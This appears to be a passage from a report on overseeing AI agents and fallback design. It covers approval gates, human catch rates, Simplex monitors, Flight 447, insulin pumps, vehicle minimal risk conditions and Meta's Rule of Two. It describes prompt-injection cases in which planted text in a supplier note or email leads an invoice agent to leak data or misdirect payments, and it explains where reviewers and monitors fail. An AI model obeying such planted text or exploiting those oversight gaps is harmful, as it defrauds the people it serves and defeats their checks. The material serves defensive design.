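People can do much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for one imaginary day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1%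 of the necessary ones.

This result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had good reason to stay alert. No real money or data was at risk. But the difference suggests that people can review a few clear requests far better than a long series of shell commands.

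An organisation therefore has to decide which requests deserve a person's attention. Suppose the finance clerk has two hours a day, enough to check 24 of the agent's 120 payments properly. Assume a proper check catches 90% of frauds and a quick glance catches 10%. If she properly checks a random fifth of the payments and glances at the rest, she catches

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of frauds.

Now suppose ordinary software sends her only the 24 riskiest payments, and these include 80% of the frauds. She catches 90% of those, or 72% of all the frauds. The software could select payments to new accounts, unusually large amounts, and payments that depend on untrusted data. The improvement depends on how well it selects, since any fraud among the other 96 payments goes through unreviewed.

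*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, recommends a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval, and some are forbidden. Developers can also reduce the number of risky actions by confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

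Asking users to choose their own rules may not help. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They could allow each action always, never or only with permission ("ask"), and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else. When the assistant asked about excessive actions, the participants approved 133 of 199. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions overall, fewer than the participants who had set no rules, yet they felt just as much in control.

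### Approving a plan

A system can ask for approval less often if a person approves a whole plan instead of each step. The reviewer can then see how the steps fit together and set aside time for a single decision. Claude Code users reject plans at a much higher rate than command prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

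Approving a plan works as a gate only if the plan contains the details the approver needs to check. A finance manager can check a list of 30 payments that includes each supplier, account and amount, but she can check almost nothing in a plan that reads "Pay this week's invoices". Software can put new accounts and unusual amounts at the top of the list so that she does not have to search for them.

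As with a single signed payment, the payment system must then reject anything that differs from what the manager approved. If the agent needs to change the plan, it should ask the manager again, and the new request should highlight only what has changed.

Some plans cannot list every action in advance because later steps depend on what the agent reads. Approving such a plan is risky because it comes close to endorsing the documents the agent will read. The manager can instead approve the harmless steps, such as collecting invoices and matching them to orders, and review the payments once the agent has assembled them.

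### Showing origins and effects

The wording of an approval request can hide the danger. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

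The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| Information in the request | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and a log of events added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
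| Same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved harmless actions more often than harmful ones by 37 percentage points with the short description and by 62 points with the last design. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference between the last two designs ranged from a 20-point reduction in harmful approvals to a 4-point increase. Volunteers also took twice as long with the last design as with the short description, which is another reason to ask for approval rarely.

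Software that tracks where each file and value came from, not the agent, should summarize each request's effect. Such software can miss harmful steps. Hossain and colleagues' tracking system detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps in a separate test, and a reviewer might read the absence of a warning about the rest as a sign of safety. Each request should therefore include a notice when information about a file's origin is missing.

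Even the exact text of a shell command may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file inside each project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives the record to a language model that decides whether to keep the result. In tests with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

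Wu and colleagues tested an automated reviewer, but a person could use the same kind of record. The invoice agent can't rehearse a real bank transfer and then undo it, but software can calculate the result and show it to the manager before she decides. Instead of "Update supplier record 4471?", she might read that all future payments to the packaging supplier would go to a new account, that the number came from an email received that morning, and that the company has used the old account for six years.

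### Using a separate channel

An attacker may also be able to falsify the approval request. The request should therefore reach the reviewer through software that the agent cannot control, and the reviewer should verify important facts through another route, such as a phone call to the supplier.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, in which a small model approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. This separates sensitive decisions from routine prompts and allows someone other than the developer waiting for the result to review them. But if the Slack message contained only the agent's own account of the action, the reviewer would have no more independent information than before.

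Refusing should be as easy as approving, and a request that nobody answers should expire unapproved. Otherwise, an urgent payment requested on a public holiday could go through because the only person entitled to stop it was away.

### Measuring the reviewer's catch rate

A company that relies on human approval should measure how often approvers catch harmful requests. Airport security services do this by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into a scan of a harmless bag and recording whether the screener notices. A company could likewise add simulated fraudulent payments to the finance clerk's requests, provided that the payment system rejects them even if she approves them. These tests would also make requests that she should reject less rare, which may keep her more alert.

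Few companies seem likely to have the records for this yet. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The tests also have to run for some time before they give a precise estimate. If the clerk catches 24 of 30 fake payments, her measured catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. It could be lower still against a thief who has studied the company's real invoices.

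## Falling back when inputs can no longer be trusted

A payment system can refuse a suspicious request and wait, but a car at motorway speed needs steering commands many times a second, even after its cameras fail. Designers of systems that cannot pause have to decide in advance what triggers the reduced fallback mode and what the system does in it.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, a widely used design. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

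For example, a fast but unproven program can sort a list, and a short check can then confirm that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the check fails, a slow program that someone has proved correct sorts the original list instead. The final result is correct even if the fast program's output is wrong.

A car can't undo a crash, so a physical system has to switch to its backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. Simplex therefore has three parts: a complex controller for normal operation, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that checks each proposed command and selects which controller is in charge. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that safety then depends only on a small part of the system, so the complex controller can use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks.

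*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule using two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every safety limit. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't crashed, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time.

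Suppose a vehicle's speed is v, its brakes can slow it at a rate b, and an obstacle is at distance d. It needs v²/2b to stop, so its state is recoverable if d is greater than that. At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 metres. But the monitor checks only once every T seconds, and in that time the complex controller might accelerate at up to a. The monitor can leave it in charge only if

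d − (vT + ½aT²) > (v + aT)²/2b.

With T = 0.1 s and a = 2 m/s², the vehicle could travel 2.0 metres before the next check and would then need 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes when the obstacle is about 42.8 metres away. The extra 2.8 metres is the margin for acting one step late.

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which checks a controller's behaviour while it operates instead of proving it safe beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes Simplex, which switches fully to the backup, from methods that adjust the complex controller's commands gradually.

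Engineers can't always verify a backup controller in advance either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification with checks during operation. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that would follow the complex controller's next move. If the monitor confirms that the sequence is safe, it allows the move and stores the sequence. If not, the system follows the last stored sequence. The researchers proved that this works, and in one case study it prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft even though their neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

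### The monitor's own inputs

These proofs depend on the code running correctly and receiving correct data. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the simple controller and the monitor run correctly. In the braking example, the data includes d and v, which come from sensors, and b, which is an assumption about the road.

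If a false reading makes every obstacle look 30 metres further away, the monitor will switch when the true distance is 12.8 metres. The simple controller will then hit the obstacle at about 59 km/h, even if it brakes perfectly. On an icy road where b is 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 80 metres to stop, so the monitor will again switch too late.

The monitor should therefore use at least one sensor that the complex controller doesn't, or one that works on a different physical principle. If engineers know that a distance reading can be wrong by up to 5 metres, they can subtract 5 metres from it before the monitor checks it, although the system will then brake earlier. They can also choose a backup that needs few inputs. On the redesigned 737 MAX, for example, MCAS switches off when its two sensors disagree.

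### Four ways to fall back

Most fallback states use one of four responses, and each can be dangerous in the wrong situation.

| Response | A suitable case | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A factory robot whose camera fails | An aircraft in flight |
| Hold the last safe state | A greenhouse heater that loses its thermometer for ten minutes | An insulin pump that keeps giving a high dose while the user's glucose falls |
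| Continue with fewer functions | An invoice agent that reads mail and prepares payments but sends none | An invoice agent that still pays existing suppliers after a thief has changed a supplier's record |
| Hand over to a person | A ship in open water, with an alert officer on the bridge | A car that wakes a sleeping driver two seconds before a bend |

Even for a train, stopping isn't always safe, as the false stops on Wrocław's bridges showed. The right choice depends on how long the system can safely wait and how many of its inputs are in doubt. A designer can also combine responses, for example by holding the last state for a minute and then handing over control.

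### Air France Flight 447

Handing over to a person spares the designer from working out what happens next, but the person may not be able to recover the situation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority. Control passed to three trained pilots, who did not save the aircraft.

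At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. The flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The Flight Safety Foundation says the aircraft responded as it was supposed to. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. One of the two copilots took the controls and pulled the nose up, and within about ten seconds it was 11 degrees above the horizon. The other copilot said they had lost the speed readings, then read out the warning messages in what BEA calls a disorganised manner. He told his colleague several times to descend.

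The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed again. By then the aircraft had climbed to almost 38,000 feet and slowed to 185 knots. A continuous stall warning had started at 2:10:51, meaning the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The copilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

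The stall warning relied on the airspeed data. Around the time the captain returned, the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. About half a minute later, the copilot correctly lowered the nose, but the speeds then became valid again and the warning came back. A monitor that goes silent when it loses its data looks the same as one that has found no problem, so it should display "unable to check" instead.

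The BEA lists among the causes the copilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure or to recognise the stall. A better handover could have made these errors less likely. The crew needed to be told clearly, in one message, that the airspeeds were unreliable, which instruments they could still use, and which protections had gone. They also needed time. The aircraft was in level flight when the autopilot disconnected, so they could probably have safely kept the same nose angle and engine power until the speeds returned.

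The person taking over must also have practised the task under similar conditions. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed in the previous six months, according to BEA's training records, so AVweb overstates when it says they had not trained with questionable airspeed readings either. That one exercise evidently did not prepare them for the real event at night, in cloud, with the captain away.

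### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

An insulin pump may hand control to its user far more often than an autopilot does. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software uses the readings to adjust the pump's background supply of insulin. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that the system is "hybrid" because users still have to program doses for their meals. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious or kill them, so the pump must not keep dosing based on readings that may be wrong.

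The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, was released in 2016 and adjusted the background dose every five minutes. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users had to calibrate the sensor with a fingerstick blood test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. If sensor data was missing or doubtful, the pump could deliver a fixed background dose for up to 90 minutes. If the problem lasted longer, it left automatic mode and returned to preset rates, and the user had to manage the rest.

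In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a three-month trial with 105 children, automatic mode was active for a median of 81% of the time. The share of time the children's glucose was in the target range rose from 56.2% to 65.0%. Automatic mode was active less often in ordinary use. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on an early hybrid system. Automatic mode was active 78% of the time after four weeks but only 63% after six months, which left almost nine hours a day without it. Ten of the children (14%) gave up automatic mode, six of them within six months.

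These figures are an upper limit on the time lost to doubtful sensor data, because users can also switch off automatic mode. They still show that a safe fallback can lose much of a system's benefit. A child whose pump repeatedly requires blood tests at night may reasonably decide to stop using automatic mode.

*New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a direct comparison in which adolescents and young adults received fewer system alerts with Medtronic's later 780G than with the 670G. They also spent more time in the target glucose range with the 780G, and a similar amount of time with low glucose. In a separate group of 28 young patients, automatic mode was active 99.82% of the time, according to *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*. However, that measurement came 48 hours after the patients had settled into automatic mode, whereas the decline in the Australian study took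 months.

### The minimal risk condition

Unlike aircraft and insulin pumps, an automated car can usually stop. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives examples of the stopped state the car should reach when it can't continue. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once.

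UN Regulation No. 157 already requires something similar of cars with automated lane keeping. The car must prompt the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, bring itself to a stop. It normally waits at least 10 seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" and apply both to systems that rely on a person to take over and to systems that don't. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), it will become binding unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months of 30 July.

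The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle comes to a full stop with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what still works; a car that has lost its forward vision, for example, can't safely look for a parking space.

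Stopping in a live lane reduces one risk but creates another, since a lorry may be close behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues, who distinguish the minimal risk condition from a safe state for this reason. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, notes that the UN text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition but stops somewhere unsafe, so regulators may not hear about such cases.

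Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group also proposed stricter rules in October for handing control to a person (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The system would keep the vehicle under control until the handover was complete, reduce its own control gradually, and take back full control if the person was driving unsafely. If too little time remained for a handover, it would stop the vehicle instead. The autopilot on Flight 447 did none of this, although without reliable airspeed it could not have done all of it.

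### Pausing and undoing a software agent

A software agent can usually stop without hurting anyone, but it may have acted on bad inputs for days before anyone notices. Suppose the finance department discovers on Friday that, since Monday, the invoice agent has been following instructions planted in an email.

The company should first pause the agent's consequential actions. The payment system has to enforce the pause, because the agent may still be following the planted text. The pause should also cover payments the agent has already scheduled with the bank.

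The company then revokes the agent's credentials, which also stops any copy of the agent running elsewhere. Revocation can take time to work because some services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. Revocation can also interrupt a batch. If the agent had sent 18 of 30 payments, someone must check the bank's records before restarting, or the company may pay 18 suppliers twice.

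The next step is to roll back the company's data, or return it to an earlier state. Restoring Sunday's backup of the supplier database would remove the thief's changes, but also a week of genuine ones. If the software has kept integrity labels and a log, the company can instead reverse only the changes that depended on the malicious email. It also needs to do this for the agent's stored memory, because a note saved on Tuesday could start the fraud again after the restart.

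Some actions can't be rolled back. An instant euro transfer arrives within about ten seconds, and a thief can then spend the money or move it to another bank. A recipient may already have read or copied an email. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't erase what the thief has read. A deleted file is gone if there is no backup. The company can ask a bank to return money or a recipient to delete a message, but either can refuse.

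Designers can make more actions reversible by delaying their final effect, which leaves time to cancel them. A payment system can hold transfers to new accounts for a day, a mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file system can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days. The delay helps only if a person or an independent check looks for problems before it ends.

Finally, the agent's software should escalate the problem to a named person through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Like Flight 447's crew, that person needs to know which inputs are in doubt, what the agent has stopped doing, and what still works. The message should include this information, list the actions already taken, and explain what will happen if nobody replies.

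### Choosing the switching threshold

A more sensitive monitor catches more bad inputs but also causes more needless fallbacks. Suppose a monitor compares two sensors 1,000 times a day and switches to the fallback state if their readings differ by more than a threshold. When both sensors work, the difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A fault in one sensor adds 4 units to the difference. The results are as follows:

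| Threshold | False alarms per day | Chance that one check misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 46 | 2% |
| 3 units | 2.7 | 16% |
| 4 units | 0.06 | 50% |

With a threshold of 2 units, the system would fall back every half hour even when nothing was wrong. Raising the threshold to 4 units would reduce these false alarms to about one every 16 days, but any one check would miss half of the faulty readings.

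The monitor can wait for several bad checks in a row. If it uses the 2-unit threshold but needs three consecutive alarms, and the variation is independent from check to check, false alarms fall to about one every 11 days. It would still detect the fault within the first three checks 93% of the time. Waiting adds a delay of two checks, which is harmless for a greenhouse but may be too long for a car. Noise that lasts for several checks would make false alarms more common than calculated here.

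Cautious assumptions have a similar effect. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules computed in advance need little computing power but can become too conservative. If engineers assume the road is always icy, the vehicle in the braking example will hand control to its brakes at over 80 metres even when the road is dry.

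The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If it used the same threshold in both directions, a reading near the limit could make it switch back and forth many times a minute. Designers can prevent this by requiring a clearly better reading before the return, such as a difference below 1 unit for a full minute. After an attack, a person should also find out what happened before the system returns to normal, because an attacker can stop sending false data and wait.

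### Triggering the fallback on purpose

An attacker who wants to disable a system may only need to trigger its monitor, not deceive it. Comparing two sensors protects a system against false values but also makes it easier to stop. The attacker must corrupt both sensors in the same way to make the system accept a false value, but he can force it into its fallback state by corrupting or jamming either one. If he has an independent 1% chance of corrupting each sensor, he has a 0.01% chance of corrupting both and about a 2% chance of corrupting at least one.

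In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping is a cautious response when something blocks a sensor's view, but the stopped cars blocked streets. Forged remote commands could disable a whole fleet. The UK paper on remote support that GlobalAutoRegs summarises includes "remote termination", which disables automated driving until someone cancels the order. Such an order needs authentication at least as strong as a command to drive.

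The invoice agent has a version of this weakness that is easier to exploit. If five suspicious emails about a supplier suspend its payments, a competitor can keep them suspended by sending five emails a week. Raising the limit to fifty would make the attack only slightly harder. The company could instead suspend changes to the supplier's bank details and continue to pay invoices that match an open order and a long-established account. This would offer less protection if the thief had already changed the record, so an employee should confirm the account by phone before payments continue.

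Narrower fallbacks reduce what an attacker gains from a false alarm. With a third sensor, a system can also outvote one bad reading and keep working. Neither helps much if the fallback is less secure than normal operation. A thief who can't get past the agent's checks might trigger so many false alarms that the company returns to paying invoices by hand, then send a fake invoice to an overworked clerk.

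## Deciding when to withhold autonomy

A fallback state temporarily suspends a system's autonomy, usually after something has gone wrong. A company also has to decide in advance which classes of action an agent should never take by itself. The decision depends on what the action is worth, how often a corrupted input would make it harmful, how bad the harm would be, and how much of that harm the gates would stop.

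### A simple rule

Let B be the benefit of letting the system act alone, p the chance that a corrupted input makes the action harmful, and L the resulting loss. A gate costs c per action and has a catch rate of g. If doing without autonomy counts as zero, the average value of each action is

- B − pL with no gate, and
- B − c − p(1 − g)L with a gate, because the gate misses a share 1 − g of the harmful actions.

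The difference between the two is pgL − c, so a gate pays if

pgL > c.

Acting behind the gate is better than withholding autonomy if

B > c + p(1 − g)L.

A gate can meet the first condition and fail the second. It then prevents more loss than it costs, but the company should still not let the system act alone. Rearranging the second condition gives the lowest acceptable catch rate:

g > 1 − (B − c)/pL.

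The following numbers are illustrative. Letting the invoice agent make a payment saves $5 of a clerk's time, and a check costs $1. One payment in 10,000 would go to a thief because of a corrupted input, and the company would lose $100,000, so the expected loss per payment, pL, is $10. The two catch rates come from the human testers and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous coding commands, and a check on payments could do better or worse.

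| Choice | Calculation | Average value per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold autonomy | | $0 |
| Act with no gate | 5 − 10 | −$5.00 |
| Gate with a 13.6% catch rate | 5 − 1 − 8.64 | −$4.64 |
| Gate with an 89% catch rate | 5 − 1 − 1.10 | +$2.90 |

The weaker gate prevents $1.36 of loss for $1, so it's better than no gate, but the company would do better to have the clerk make the payments. Any gate that catches less than 60% leads to the same conclusion.

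A careful human check would also cost more than $1. If it takes five minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50 and has to catch more than 75% of frauds to be worthwhile. A company that has a person check every payment carefully may therefore save little by using an agent.

### Uncertain numbers

The result is sensitive to p, which is hard to measure because fraud is rare. With the 89% gate, the payments stop being worthwhile if p rises above about 1 in 2,750. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 payments in a row without a fraud, which would take 250 working days at 120 payments a day. Even then, the company would have learned little about the risk from a thief who had not yet tried.

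Thieves deceive clerks too, so withholding autonomy also carries a risk, which the rule ignores. Suppose a clerk working alone would pay a thief once in 20,000 payments. Withholding autonomy then has an average value of −$5 instead of zero, and even the agent with the 13.6% gate does slightly better, at −$4.64. A company that assumes its clerks are never deceived may choose the more dangerous option.

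Gates also hold some honest payments. If the gate wrongly holds 3% of payments and releasing each one costs $10 in staff time, c rises by 30 cents. This doesn't change the choice here, but it would if the agent saved only $2.25 per payment. The extra cost would then lower the value of the 89% gate from 15 cents per payment to −15 cents.

### Attackers choose their targets

An average value of p can hide a small group of payments with a much higher risk of fraud. Suppose 1% of the company's payments go to recently changed accounts, and these include 90% of the frauds. Estimating p separately for these payments and for the rest changes the answer about when to withhold autonomy.

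| Payments to | p | Value with no gate | Value with an 89% gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing accounts | 1 in 99,000 | +$3.99 | +$3.89 |
| Recently changed accounts | 1 in 111 | −$895 | −$95 |

The company should withhold autonomy for payments to recently changed accounts, because a gate would have to catch more than 99.5% of frauds to make autonomy worthwhile there. It can let the agent pay long-standing accounts without a gate, since the gate would cost slightly more than it saves. This split is worth an average of $3.95 per payment across all payments, compared with $2.90 for putting the same gate in front of every payment.

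Once a person confirms every new account, thieves have more reason to exploit old ones, for example by taking over a supplier's existing account. If p for long-standing accounts rises above 1 in 89,000, the gate pays for itself there too, so the company has to recalculate as the attacks change.

An attacker can also choose a moment when the gate is weak. A fraudulent request sent on the Friday before a public holiday may reach a tired clerk with a full queue. The catch rate is then lowest when p is highest, so a loss estimate that uses the average of each is too low. The estimate is also too low if thieves target the largest payments and the company uses the average payment as L.

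### Losses that come together or cannot be undone

The rule compares averages, which can hide the risk of a very large loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 on a given day. If the copies fail independently, a loss occurs on about one day in ten, nearly always at a single company. If one email works on every copy, all 1,000 companies lose money on the same day, for a total of $100 million, but this happens on only one day in 10,000. The average loss is $10,000 a day in both cases, but a bank or insurer that could easily cover the small losses might not survive the large one.

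A single company can face the same problem over time. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each working day of emptying the company's accounts, it has about a 22% chance of doing so within ten years. Small daily savings don't make up for that, because a bankrupt company can't earn the money back. The company should decide the most it is willing to lose, have the payment system enforce that limit, and only then compare averages.

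Reducing L can work just as well as stopping attacks, though designers often pay less attention to it. If holding each payment for a day let the company recover 80% of stolen money, L would fall to $20,000. Before subtracting the cost of the delay, an agent with no other gate would then be worth $3 per payment, about the same as one with the 89% gate. Some losses, such as a death or a published secret, can't be reduced afterwards.

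### Combining gates

If two gates fail independently, they both miss (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) of harmful actions. Two such gates with 89% catch rates would together miss 1.21%. In the original example, the second gate would cost $1 and prevent 98 cents of loss, so it would not quite be worth adding.

With L at $1 million, pL is $100. One gate gives a value of 5 − 1 − 11 = −$7.00, while two independent gates give 5 − 2 − 1.21 = +$1.79, so letting the agent act is worthwhile only with the second gate. But if the second gate catches only half of the harmful actions that the first one misses, 5.5% of harmful actions get through, and the value is 5 − 2 − 5.50 = −$2.50. The company would then be wrong to let the agent act, even though each gate still catches 89% of harmful actions when tested alone.

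A company should test a second gate on attacks that get past the first, because gates that fail for the same reason catch fewer attacks together than their separate catch rates imply. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the human testers to the classifier raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which would be worth about 6 cents per payment in the original example.

### The Rule of Two

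A company that can't estimate p or g can assume that an injection will succeed and limit what the agent is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, takes this approach. It lists three properties an agent may have:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally, for example by editing a record or sending an email.

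Meta wants agents to have no more than two of these three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three "should not be permitted to operate autonomously" and requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea partly from a guideline added to *Chromium Docs* in 2019 and quoted by Willison (2025). The guideline lets programmers of the Chromium browser combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

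In the decision rule, removing A reduces p, and removing B or C reduces L. Meta gives an example of each choice. A travel assistant can read the web and a customer's private details, but a person confirms every booking. A research assistant can browse freely, but only in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems, but software filters what it reads according to who wrote it.

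An agent may also switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the internet and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' email (A), uses supplier records (B) and sends money (C). Removing A would mean reading only email from verified suppliers, but the agent would still accept email from a thief who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. Removing C would mean the agent prepares payments for a person to send.

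Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule, which covers harmful changes as well as data theft. His own "lethal trifecta" warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, but it covered only data theft. He objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to anything private. Making an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

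Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but designers still have to decide which systems are sensitive, and they can easily get this wrong. Suppose another agent at the company reads supplier emails and writes summaries to a shared folder. The folder contains no secrets and can't move money, so a designer may decide that this email agent lacks B. If the invoice agent later treats the summaries as trusted, a thief can use the email agent to influence it. Willison's objection would apply to the email agent as soon as someone let it write to the folder.

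Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice because filters do so badly against attackers who adapt. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. If an agent has all three properties and its human reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the agent follows the rule, but most of its harmful actions still get through.

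### Official guidance on AI agents

Governments have mostly issued advice rather than law on what agents may do alone. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies wrote that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." By that standard, the invoice agent could sort mail and match invoices to orders, but it probably could not pay the invoices.

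The agencies are less strict elsewhere in the same document. They tell organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval, which implies that such actions are acceptable with approval. This may be a precaution for agents that start with a low-risk task and move on to something riskier, since the agencies also call for controls to stop agents from doing so.

They are clearer that decisions about when a person must approve an action should be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system". If the agent made these decisions, planted text could lead it to treat a payment to a new account as too routine to need approval.

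The agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which roughly correspond to L and p in the decision rule. They suggest having several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and a person as well when the stakes are high. Several agents built on one model may all miss the same attack, so the combined catch rate is hard to estimate from the number of approvals.

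This guidance is not binding, and the agencies describe it as general material rather than legal advice. Many organisations are already ignoring it. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the agencies warn that agents operate in critical infrastructure and that most organisations give agents far more access than the organisations can safely monitor.

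Guidance for industrial control systems, such as those that run dams and water treatment plants, is stricter about language models. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model may invent plausible but false information. They also advise operators to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

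CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out to the AI system but gives it no permanent connection back in. A corrupted model could then produce bad recommendations but could not open a valve. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies' guidance is voluntary.

### Human oversight in EU law

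The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirement for human oversight covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system "in a safe state".

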